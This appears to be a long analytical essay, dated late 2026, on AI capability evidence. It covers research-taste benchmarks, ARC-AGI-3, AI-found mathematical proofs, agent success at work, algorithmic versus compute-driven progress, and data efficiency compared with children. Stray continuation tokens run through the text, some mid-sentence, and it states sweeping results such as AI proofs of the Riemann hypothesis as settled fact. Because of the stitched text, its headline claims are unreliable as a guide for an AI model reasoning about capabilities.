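Research also requires deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the last one. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately from programming in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new problems in AI development, such as selecting text for pretraining, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them. The model under test described each experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single graphics processor and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of processor time.

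Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts got the same budget and the same coding model, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each problem was the baseline. If a model needed 10 hours of processor time to reach a result that took the best expert 20, it scored 2.

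The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison was demanding because it set the average of the model's attempts against the best human attempt. On this part of research, the model was better than good specialists. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 that an expert's run cost including salary.

The score, which measures how quickly a model reaches a good result, has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. But the quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

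The problems were also unusually convenient because every experiment produced a fast, accurate score. Researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, the older Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the experts never tried the harder version, so they might have scored lower too.

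The transcripts show more specific weaknesses. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. But the models were no less original than people. None of their 540 official submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Most of the experts' submissions combined published methods, and 8 per cent modified one. Forty hours on one processor may be too little to invent something new.

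### Choosing what to study

People set the problems in TasteVal, and models do less well when they have to judge for themselves what is worth doing. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for the best models a year earlier.

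*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had already compared the proposals and talked through their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their judgments 60 per cent of the time. The estimated agreement among people was 77 per cent and chance would give 50, so the model had little more than a third of the human advantage over chance.

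*IdeaTaste (2026)* compares more than 90,000 research proposals from six models with papers that human researchers later published in the same areas. The proposals often matched the papers' problems and motivations, but matched their concrete methods and plans much less often. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

Both tests treat human choices as the correct answer, so a model with unusual ideas that worked would score badly. Finding out whether the ideas worked would require carrying out the research. The results are therefore weaker evidence than TasteVal's, where the experiments were run. METR's finding partly avoids this problem because its researchers judged whether each design was useful to them rather than whether it resembled their own.

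### Puzzles without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how players handle unfamiliar games. Each environment is a small game on a grid of coloured squares, with several levels and no instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and observing what changes.

The score for each completed level is the number of actions people needed divided by the number the model used, with the result squared. If people needed 20 actions, a model that used 40 gets a quarter of the credit, and one that used 200 gets 1 per cent. A model can therefore score very low by using many more actions than people needed, as well as by not finishing levels.

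At launch, people could solve every environment, and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified this result, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the same set-up, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

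Models went from almost nothing to human efficiency on this test in eight months, so it is no longer good evidence that scaled models can't handle unfamiliar puzzles. But the software around the model accounted for about 30 points of Astra's perfect score, and people wrote or at least chose that software with the test in mind. The standard result is a fairer measure of how a model handles a new situation by itself, and it is still below the human level. Developers can also train models on similar games once a test's format is public. How well the models now play doesn't show how much experience they needed to get this far.

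### Mathematics

The clearest successes are in mathematics, where the latest results go beyond anything a single person has done. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that describes how the prime numbers are spread out.

In the same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in only thousands of steps. The proofs show that the permanent has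 no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

People contributed very different amounts to these results. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. The algorithm solves a standard logic problem in fewer steps than most specialists had believed possible. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the Google DeepMind agents that proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. The outside experts who accepted OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, said that the proof relied on earlier human work without properly crediting it.

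A few famous cases could be lucky or carefully chosen, so the pseudonymous writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked what had happened to each (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

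Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Some mathematicians had suspected that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, since a computer can try enormous numbers of candidates, but these figures don't support that.

These results answer several older objections. Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *「超知能」近づく？*, after the summer, that the mathematical breakthroughs AI companies were advertising were less novel than they appeared. That claim is hard to maintain for problems this old and well known. Before the autumn, Epoch AI was still asking the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could *ever* solve a Millennium Prize problem, a class that includes the Riemann hypothesis. The models also could not have memorised the answers, because the problems were unsolved. Proof checkers accept many of the proofs,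 which removes most doubt about their correctness.

The count of problems that AI has solved is a limited measure of human level because it leaves out failed attempts, and a company can make far more attempts than a mathematician can. It also covers only questions that somebody had already stated precisely, so it doesn't measure the ability to decide which questions to ask, which is a large part of a mathematician's work.

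### Work inside companies

Evidence from real workplaces looks much less impressive. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a November follow-up from OpenAI on how often its agents finish tasks without help. In October, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, so agents still usually needed help with tasks of either length.

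Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of these two ranges gives a 50 per cent horizon inside OpenAI of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks, and an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gets a similar 80 per cent horizon of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data, and about 9 minutes from Google's. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates for the same models at 80 per cent success are 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

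Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long a job an agent will finish at work. His exact ratios are less certain, because he estimates the benchmark figures from an index of general capability instead of using METR's measurements. The two kinds of test also define failure differently. METR's tasks are solvable and clearly stated, whereas a researcher may give an agent a vague or impossible request. A human colleague might also ask questions about such a request, and that would count as needing help. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the growth since March may not come only from improved ability.

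Success rates differ widely between types of work, which averages don't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead its own capabilities index, which combines many tests. The result concerns one small research organisation, whose work may be harder to delegate than most office work.

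### What the tests leave out

The most common objection to high scores used to be contamination, meaning that a model may have seen a test's answers in training and be repeating them. Private problems such as TasteVal's make this unlikely, and open mathematical problems rule it out. Even where contamination is possible, it doesn't always show up in the results. In *IdeaTaste*, models trained before the human papers came out matched more of the human ideas than newer models that might have read them.

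The objection that has held up best is about which tasks get tested. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that tests favour work that is self-contained and easy to check, while many real jobs are neither. Reinforcement learning favours the same kind of work, so models get the most practice at the skills that are easiest to measure.

The measured trend may depend on what developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a recent speed-up in AI progress on three measures that lean heavily on programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. This last test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. It also has only about a year of earlier results, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

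Outside evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. These conditions are a reason to value tests that outsiders can repeat on public models, though they don't suggest that either report is wrong.

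This evidence covers almost no physical skill. A model can take every test described above by reading, writing and choosing actions on a screen, so none of them shows whether it could do the housework that Minsky's factory robots couldn't manage. In 2025 METR extended its method to self-driving and to operating a computer through its screen, but the data were less solid than for software.

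## How much of the progress is brute force?

Test scores rose while developers were buying more compute and improving their methods, so the scores alone don't show which contributed more. The two are easiest to start separating in chess, because the task has stayed the same for decades and programs with very different designs can play each other.

### From search to judgement

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by exhaustive search. It examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second and scored the positions at the end of each line of play. Stockfish, the free program that won the 2016 computer championship, worked in much the same way at 70 million positions a second. Stockfish scored positions with a weighted sum, like ADALINE's, of features people had chosen, such as king safety.

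Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program AlphaZero only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. The search then concentrates on promising moves that it has not yet explored much. AlphaZero learned by playing itself. Training adjusted the expected results towards the real ones and the move probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, which improved later searches.

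AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, about one for every 900 that Stockfish examined. In a hundred games against Stockfish at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than Stockfish but probably did more arithmetic. Its network has 27.6 million weights, so evaluating one position takes at least 55 million operations, and the 80,000 positions it searched each second took more than 4 trillion. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads, which at a typical 3 billion cycles a second gave it about 2,700 cycles per position. Training took much more computation still. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, during which 5,000 specialised chips generated its practice games. The machine that played the match had four such chips, which would have needed about seven months to generate the same games.

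### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed the search altogether. They collected 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second each. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to predict the evaluations. Their largest version, with 270 million weights, plays by predicting the value of each legal move and picking the best.

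The chess program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. Memorised positions can't explain these results, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among programs. On its rating scale, a program rated 400 points above its opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's principles.

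| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer with 270 million weights | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | 2935 |

Leela's network without search came within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero with search, so better judgement can replace a good deal of search. But search still added more than 400 points to either network. Enlarging the transformer from 136 to 270 million weights raised its rating by only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues suspect that further progress needs a better design or better training.

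Much of the search had moved into training, since Stockfish had to search to produce the judgements the transformer learned from. Playing also takes over a trillion operations per move, because the transformer has about 30 legal moves to judge each time.

Learned judgement can also succeed where search struggles. In a fortress, the weaker side can hold out forever, but a search scores the other side as ahead because it still has more pieces at the end of every line calculated. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a network finding the only drawing move in such a position and correctly evaluating it as a draw. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another network, from the Leela project, beat a player rated above 2100 by 5–0 without search. That player was well below grandmaster level, so the match is weak evidence that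 the network plays at that level.

Stockfish was still the strongest chess program in 2025, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). By then it also used a small neural network designed to run fast. One move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the previous sums instead of recomputing them. Stockfish kept its fast search and used the network to replace its handwritten rules for evaluating positions, which had been the hardest part to write.

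### Measuring better methods

Researchers measure how much methods contribute to progress in language models by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when the compute needed for a fixed result falls. Suppose a developer needed 6 × 10²⁴ operations last year to train a model that answers 70 per cent of a test's questions correctly. If this year's methods reach the same score with 10²⁴ operations, efficiency has risen sixfold. If the developer also uses four times as much compute as last year, the new model should be as good as one trained by the old methods with 24 times last year's compute.

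Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency does rise about sixfold a year. They first placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that a model scores about 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Then they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, and capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. The best models were also improving by 0.297 units a year beyond what their compute explained. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore

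exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Total frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, so by this estimate methods accounted for slightly more than half of the progress. "Methods" here means everything except training compute, including better data.

The yearly gain from methods is very uncertain. The estimate is fourfold based on Llama 2 alone and twentyfold based on Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Methods could therefore account for anywhere from none to most of the progress.

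MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching a wasteful model with much less compute is easy, so the lower estimates are a better guide to progress at the frontier.

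In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and some took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-3, a 2026 model would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, or 13 times the 10²⁶ figure.

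This is strong evidence that raw compute can't explain all of the progress. However, a reader commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that "most" models may not include the largest ones. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical.

Radar Digital reports that some of Claude's gains, like o3's, came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. This is in one sense a better method, but it is also another way to use compute, so whether such gains count as brute force depends partly on whether one attributes them to the method or to the compute.

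### Improvements that need scale

A more basic problem is that some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in which mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Mixture of experts is a design, used in Kimi K3, that uses only part of the network for each token.

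A developer who moves from the old design at a compute level of 10²⁰ to the new one at 10²⁵ gains as much as the old design would from 400,000 times the compute. If the developer adds the compute first, it contributes a factor of 100,000 and the new design contributes a factor of 4. If the developer switches designs first, the new design contributes a factor of only 1.1 and the compute contributes about 364,000. The total is the same in either order, and the result doesn't show which division of the credit is right.

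Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this pattern in experiments with models of up to 29 million weights. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend held up to a typical 2023 compute budget, switching to an early transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. That is a very long extrapolation, so a small error in the slope would change the figure considerably. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at large scale at only 10 to 50 times.

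Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than a factor of two each, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a combined factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. At 2023 budgets, the team attributes 88 per cent of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose value grows with compute, the transformer and Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between weights and data.

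The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. If a developer keeps the same mixture-of-experts transformer and only increases its training compute each year, the model's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so that comparison shows no algorithmic progress.

Davidson argues that this matters less over short periods. In another invented example, a company trains with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would need 10²⁶ to match the 2026 model, which suggests a gain of 3.3. If the company tests the new methods at the 2025 budget, the gain is 2.5. The bias is modest because compute only tripled. This is a good argument for companies that compare each model with the last one, as Davidson guesses they do, but not for comparisons that span a decade.

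Gains at a small scale look slow. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models that combined the public designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains amount to less than a doubling per year, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold per year. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Patel and Han left out everything after pretraining and used ten fairly easy tests.

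The result for data is also only partly due to brute force, because it depended on both collecting more text and choosing it well. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on the whole web, but their makers also trained programs to pick out the most useful text.

Patel and Han think that better designs mattered mainly because they made large amounts of compute usable. In a very large run, the corrections to the weights can grow out of control, or the chips can run out of memory. A design that prevents these problems may not reduce the compute needed for a small run, but without it the extra compute in a large run would be wasted.

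### The compute behind better methods

Finding better methods takes compute too. If a developer tries 200 ideas and spends 1 per cent of the final run's compute on each, the experiments cost twice as much compute as the final run. Measures of algorithmic efficiency leave these experiments out because they include only the training of the finished model. Epoch AI's figure of 2.788 million processor-hours for DeepSeek-V3, whose developer had limited access to the best chips, also covers only the final run.

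Small experiments can also miss the best ideas. In Davidson's example, mixture of experts saves about 9 per cent of the compute at 10²⁰ operations, and a researcher might reasonably drop the design because the saving is so small. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such improvements harder to discover as well as less useful. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include a similar link by assuming that investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress.

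Better choices of experiment could weaken the link. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by IT之家, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little, though he still considers compute an important foundation for that research. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now reports how it divides its compute. Regular figures from several companies would make it much easier to see how much compute it takes to develop better methods.

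### What is left of the Bitter Lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* recommends general methods that make good use of growing compute, and most of this evidence supports it. AlphaZero used search and learning, the two methods Sutton named, to surpass chess programs built on decades of hand-written knowledge. The transformer was probably the most valuable change in language models because its advantage grew with scale.

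Stockfish is a less clear example of brute force. Its network learned from the evaluations of an earlier version that relied on human rules of thumb, so its weights probably still contain some human chess knowledge.

The evidence shows that methods matter, and the essay doesn't claim otherwise. If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, a developer who had kept the LSTM and relied on compute alone would have needed hundreds of times as much compute by 2023. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 352-fold increase takes more than four years.

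## Do people learn from little data in a way that scaled models do not?

Scaling works by giving a model more experience than any person could gather in a lifetime. Critics think something is missing, because people become competent after a modest amount of practice, and a model that needs thousands of times as much must be learning less from each example. They expect more data to raise the model's skill but not how much it learns from each example, so it will stay weak wherever examples are scarce, as they are for a rare disease or a law that passed last week.

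Scaling can, within limits, increase how much a model learns from each example. According to the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, a model with unlimited weights would reach Chinchilla's loss after about 190 billion tokens, whereas Chinchilla needed 1.4 trillion. Making the model larger can therefore reduce the data needed to reach that loss by at most a factor of about seven, and the gap in data between models and children is much larger.

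### Words heard and tokens read

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child in a talkative home hears up to a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. A keen reader may reach 400 million by age 20. Children in homes with little talk may hear only a tenth as much, about 6 million words by age five, and can still learn the rules of a new board game.

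Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, cite evidence that children handle grammar like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. If a token averages three quarters of a word, that is about 25 trillion words, or half a million times as many as the children heard.

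This ratio exaggerates the difference because V4 also learned to program and do mathematics at a level no five-year-old can reach. Frank adds that researchers usually test models on hard problems, and children on simple ones with plenty of help. A fair comparison has to give both the same task.

Driving shows how hard it is to compare the amount of data that people and models need. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer got a licence as a teenager after 50 supervised hours, perhaps 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, but most of those come from running a taxi service, and nobody knows how few the software could have learned from. The teenager had also spent years watching other people drive.

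### Characters from a single example

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) notes that neural networks can achieve error rates below 1 per cent on handwritten digits after training on thousands of examples of each. People can recognise a new character after seeing it once. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this ability with Omniglot, a set of characters from 50 alphabets. The learner sees one image of an unfamiliar character and must find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. People were wrong at most 4.5 per cent of the time, and might have done better if they had been paid for accuracy.

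Lake's program, Bayesian Program Learning, represents a character as instructions for drawing it. It chooses a number of strokes, builds each stroke from a library of short pen movements, and sets where the stroke starts relative to earlier ones. When drawing the character, it adds small random changes in shape and position, like those in handwriting. It learns the probability of each choice from recordings of people drawing characters in other alphabets.

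Given one image, the program uses Bayes' rule to find the instructions that most probably produced it. A plus sign could be two strokes that cross or four short strokes that meet in the middle. If both fit the ink equally well and each stroke makes the instructions ten times less probable, the two-stroke version is a hundred times as probable as the four-stroke version. To classify a second image, the program calculates how probable that image would be if the same instructions had produced it.

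*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) compared Bayesian Program Learning with neural networks after training on either 30 other alphabets or only five, which is closer to the number most people know.

| Learner | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | about 4.2% |
| Simple image network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
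| Prototypical network, trained on one-example tasks | 13.7% | 30.1% |

Losing 25 alphabets barely affected the program but roughly doubled the networks' errors. Part of the program's advantage came from better information, because it learned from pen movements and the networks received only finished images. The rest came from its built-in assumption that characters consist of strokes.

Networks did catch up on classification. One reached an error rate of 1.5 per cent with the help of rotated and distorted copies of the training characters. Among methods that did not use such copies, Lake's program had the lowest error rate until *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) presented a network that outperformed both the program and people by comparing two images part by part. That network's design also included helpful structure, though much less than a theory of handwriting.

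Recognition was one of five tasks in the challenge. The same program can also draw new examples of a character it has seen once, and judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. By 2019 nobody had attempted all five tasks with a single neural network.

In 2025, Conor Heins and colleagues at the company Verses compared AXIOM, a probabilistic agent with no neural network, with two strong neural agents. AXIOM assumes that a screen shows objects that move and collide, and it uses Bayesian updating to learn how they behave and which collisions earn points. It had 10,000 actions to learn each of ten simple video games, and it did at least as well as both neural agents on all of them. But the team designed the games itself and gave them plain, single-coloured objects that suit AXIOM's assumptions. As with Omniglot, the result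 shows how much data a correct assumption can save, but not where a machine would get such assumptions for a field that nobody has analysed.

### Grammar from a child's share of text

Language is a harder case, since nobody has written a program that explains it. In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Recent rules limit training to about ten passes through the text, so a model trained on 100 million words may still process a billion in total, far more than a child hears.

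Its best-known test, BLiMP, consists of pairs such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Individual people choose correctly nearly 90 per cent of the time. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best BabyLM entry scored 81 per cent with 10 million words and 86 per cent with 100 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words are comparable with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens. Most of the extra text makes little difference to this kind of judgement.

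Small models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into the question "is the dog that is barking hungry?", a speaker has to move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. A learner following the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would get this wrong. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat chance on forming questions, and that increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words did not help. They conclude that language models have neither proved nor disproved the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that children need inborn grammatical constraints.

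The models' knowledge of the world is weaker still. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the leading entries in the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026. They scored between 36 and 41 per cent on a test of everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5 per cent. In the larger track, the model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) had the best score on a test of elementary world knowledge, 59.5 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

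An autonomous AI research system, Qiushi Engine, built the top entry in the smaller track. It reviewed the literature, ran experiments and used its findings to improve its earlier model. The entry averaged 42.25 over nine measures, against 41.80 for the best entry from another team. The margin is small, but the result suggests that scaled models may help find the more data-efficient methods that critics say they lack.

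BabyLM also allows a rough check of two common explanations for children's success. Frank suggests that children benefit from seeing and touching what people talk about, and from taking part in conversation. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* likewise attributes their speed to how they learn rather than how much they hear. Yet in 2025 the only entry trained on pictures and text scored below the organisers' own models, and models that got feedback from a larger teacher model generally did worse than those trained on text without feedback. These setups imitate childhood only crudely, so the results are weak evidence against either explanation, but they do show that adding pictures or a teacher model is not enough by itself.

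The kind of text a model is trained on seems to matter little. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on Wikipedia.

### Fixed data and plenty of compute

Compute is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers want models to learn more from each token. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained every model on the same 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With the usual training settings, more passes over the data or more weights eventually made the models worse, because they began to memorise the text.

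Much stronger weight decay solved this. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. The best setting was up to 30 times the customary one. The loss then followed

*L* = 0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43

where *N* is the number of weights in billions. At 1.4 billion weights the first term is only about 0.035, so even an infinitely large model would do hardly any better.

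Averaging three separately trained models with 300 million weights each gave a lower loss than the formula predicts for a single model of any size, perhaps because each model learns different patterns from the same text. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match large groups of large models. A single 300-million-weight model trained to imitate eight others kept 83 per cent of the improvement, so most of the benefit doesn't require running the whole group.

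Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got a further gain by also training the model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which makes memorised phrases less useful. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. They also found that diffusion language models, which had seemed to learn more from repeated text than ordinary ones, lost that advantage when both were trained with strong weight decay. The diffusion model's loss fell from 3.60 to 3.48, while the ordinary model's fell from 3.88 to 3.42.

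More compute can therefore improve sample efficiency somewhat, which counts against the strict form of the critics' argument. Closing the half-a-million-fold gap between V4 and a five-year-old would take about eight 5.17-fold gains multiplied together. Researchers have achieved one such gain so far, at a small scale, and separate improvements often overlap, so their gains may not fully multiply.

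Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes going much further in the same direction by training enormous models on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with very large corrections to the weights, until they stop memorising and start to generalise as people do. Gwern considers the theory unlikely to be right.

### What the critics would build

Yann LeCun thinks that scaling language models won't lead to human-level AI because they learn by predicting words. His alternative is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and what an action will do. LeCun's design compresses a scene to its important features and predicts only those, because a network that had to predict every pixel of a video would waste computation on details such as fluttering leaves. A robot that used one version of the design moved objects it had never seen before.

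Predicting tokens may not prevent a model from learning about the world. Transformer describes a network that was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet formed an internal picture of the board. Another network gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map contained impossible streets. World models also need a lot of data. The head of the start-up Odyssey puts current general-purpose world models at about the level of GPT-2, and better ones will need large amounts of first-person video, which is much harder to collect than text.

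In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100. He likened today's models to the first student and said he would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says that AI has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". He has said little about what should replace current training, so there is no method to test yet.

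David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton want machines to learn from the consequences of their own actions. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that imitating human data can't take a system far beyond what people know. Many people cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* in support of language models, but he objects that these models rely heavily on human knowledge in the form of text. Silver has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that is meant to do without human data.

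Their remedy, learning from experience, addresses a shortage of human examples, but a machine can still use that experience very inefficiently. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, but it played 44 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Needing that much experience is practical in a simulated game but much less so in a hospital.

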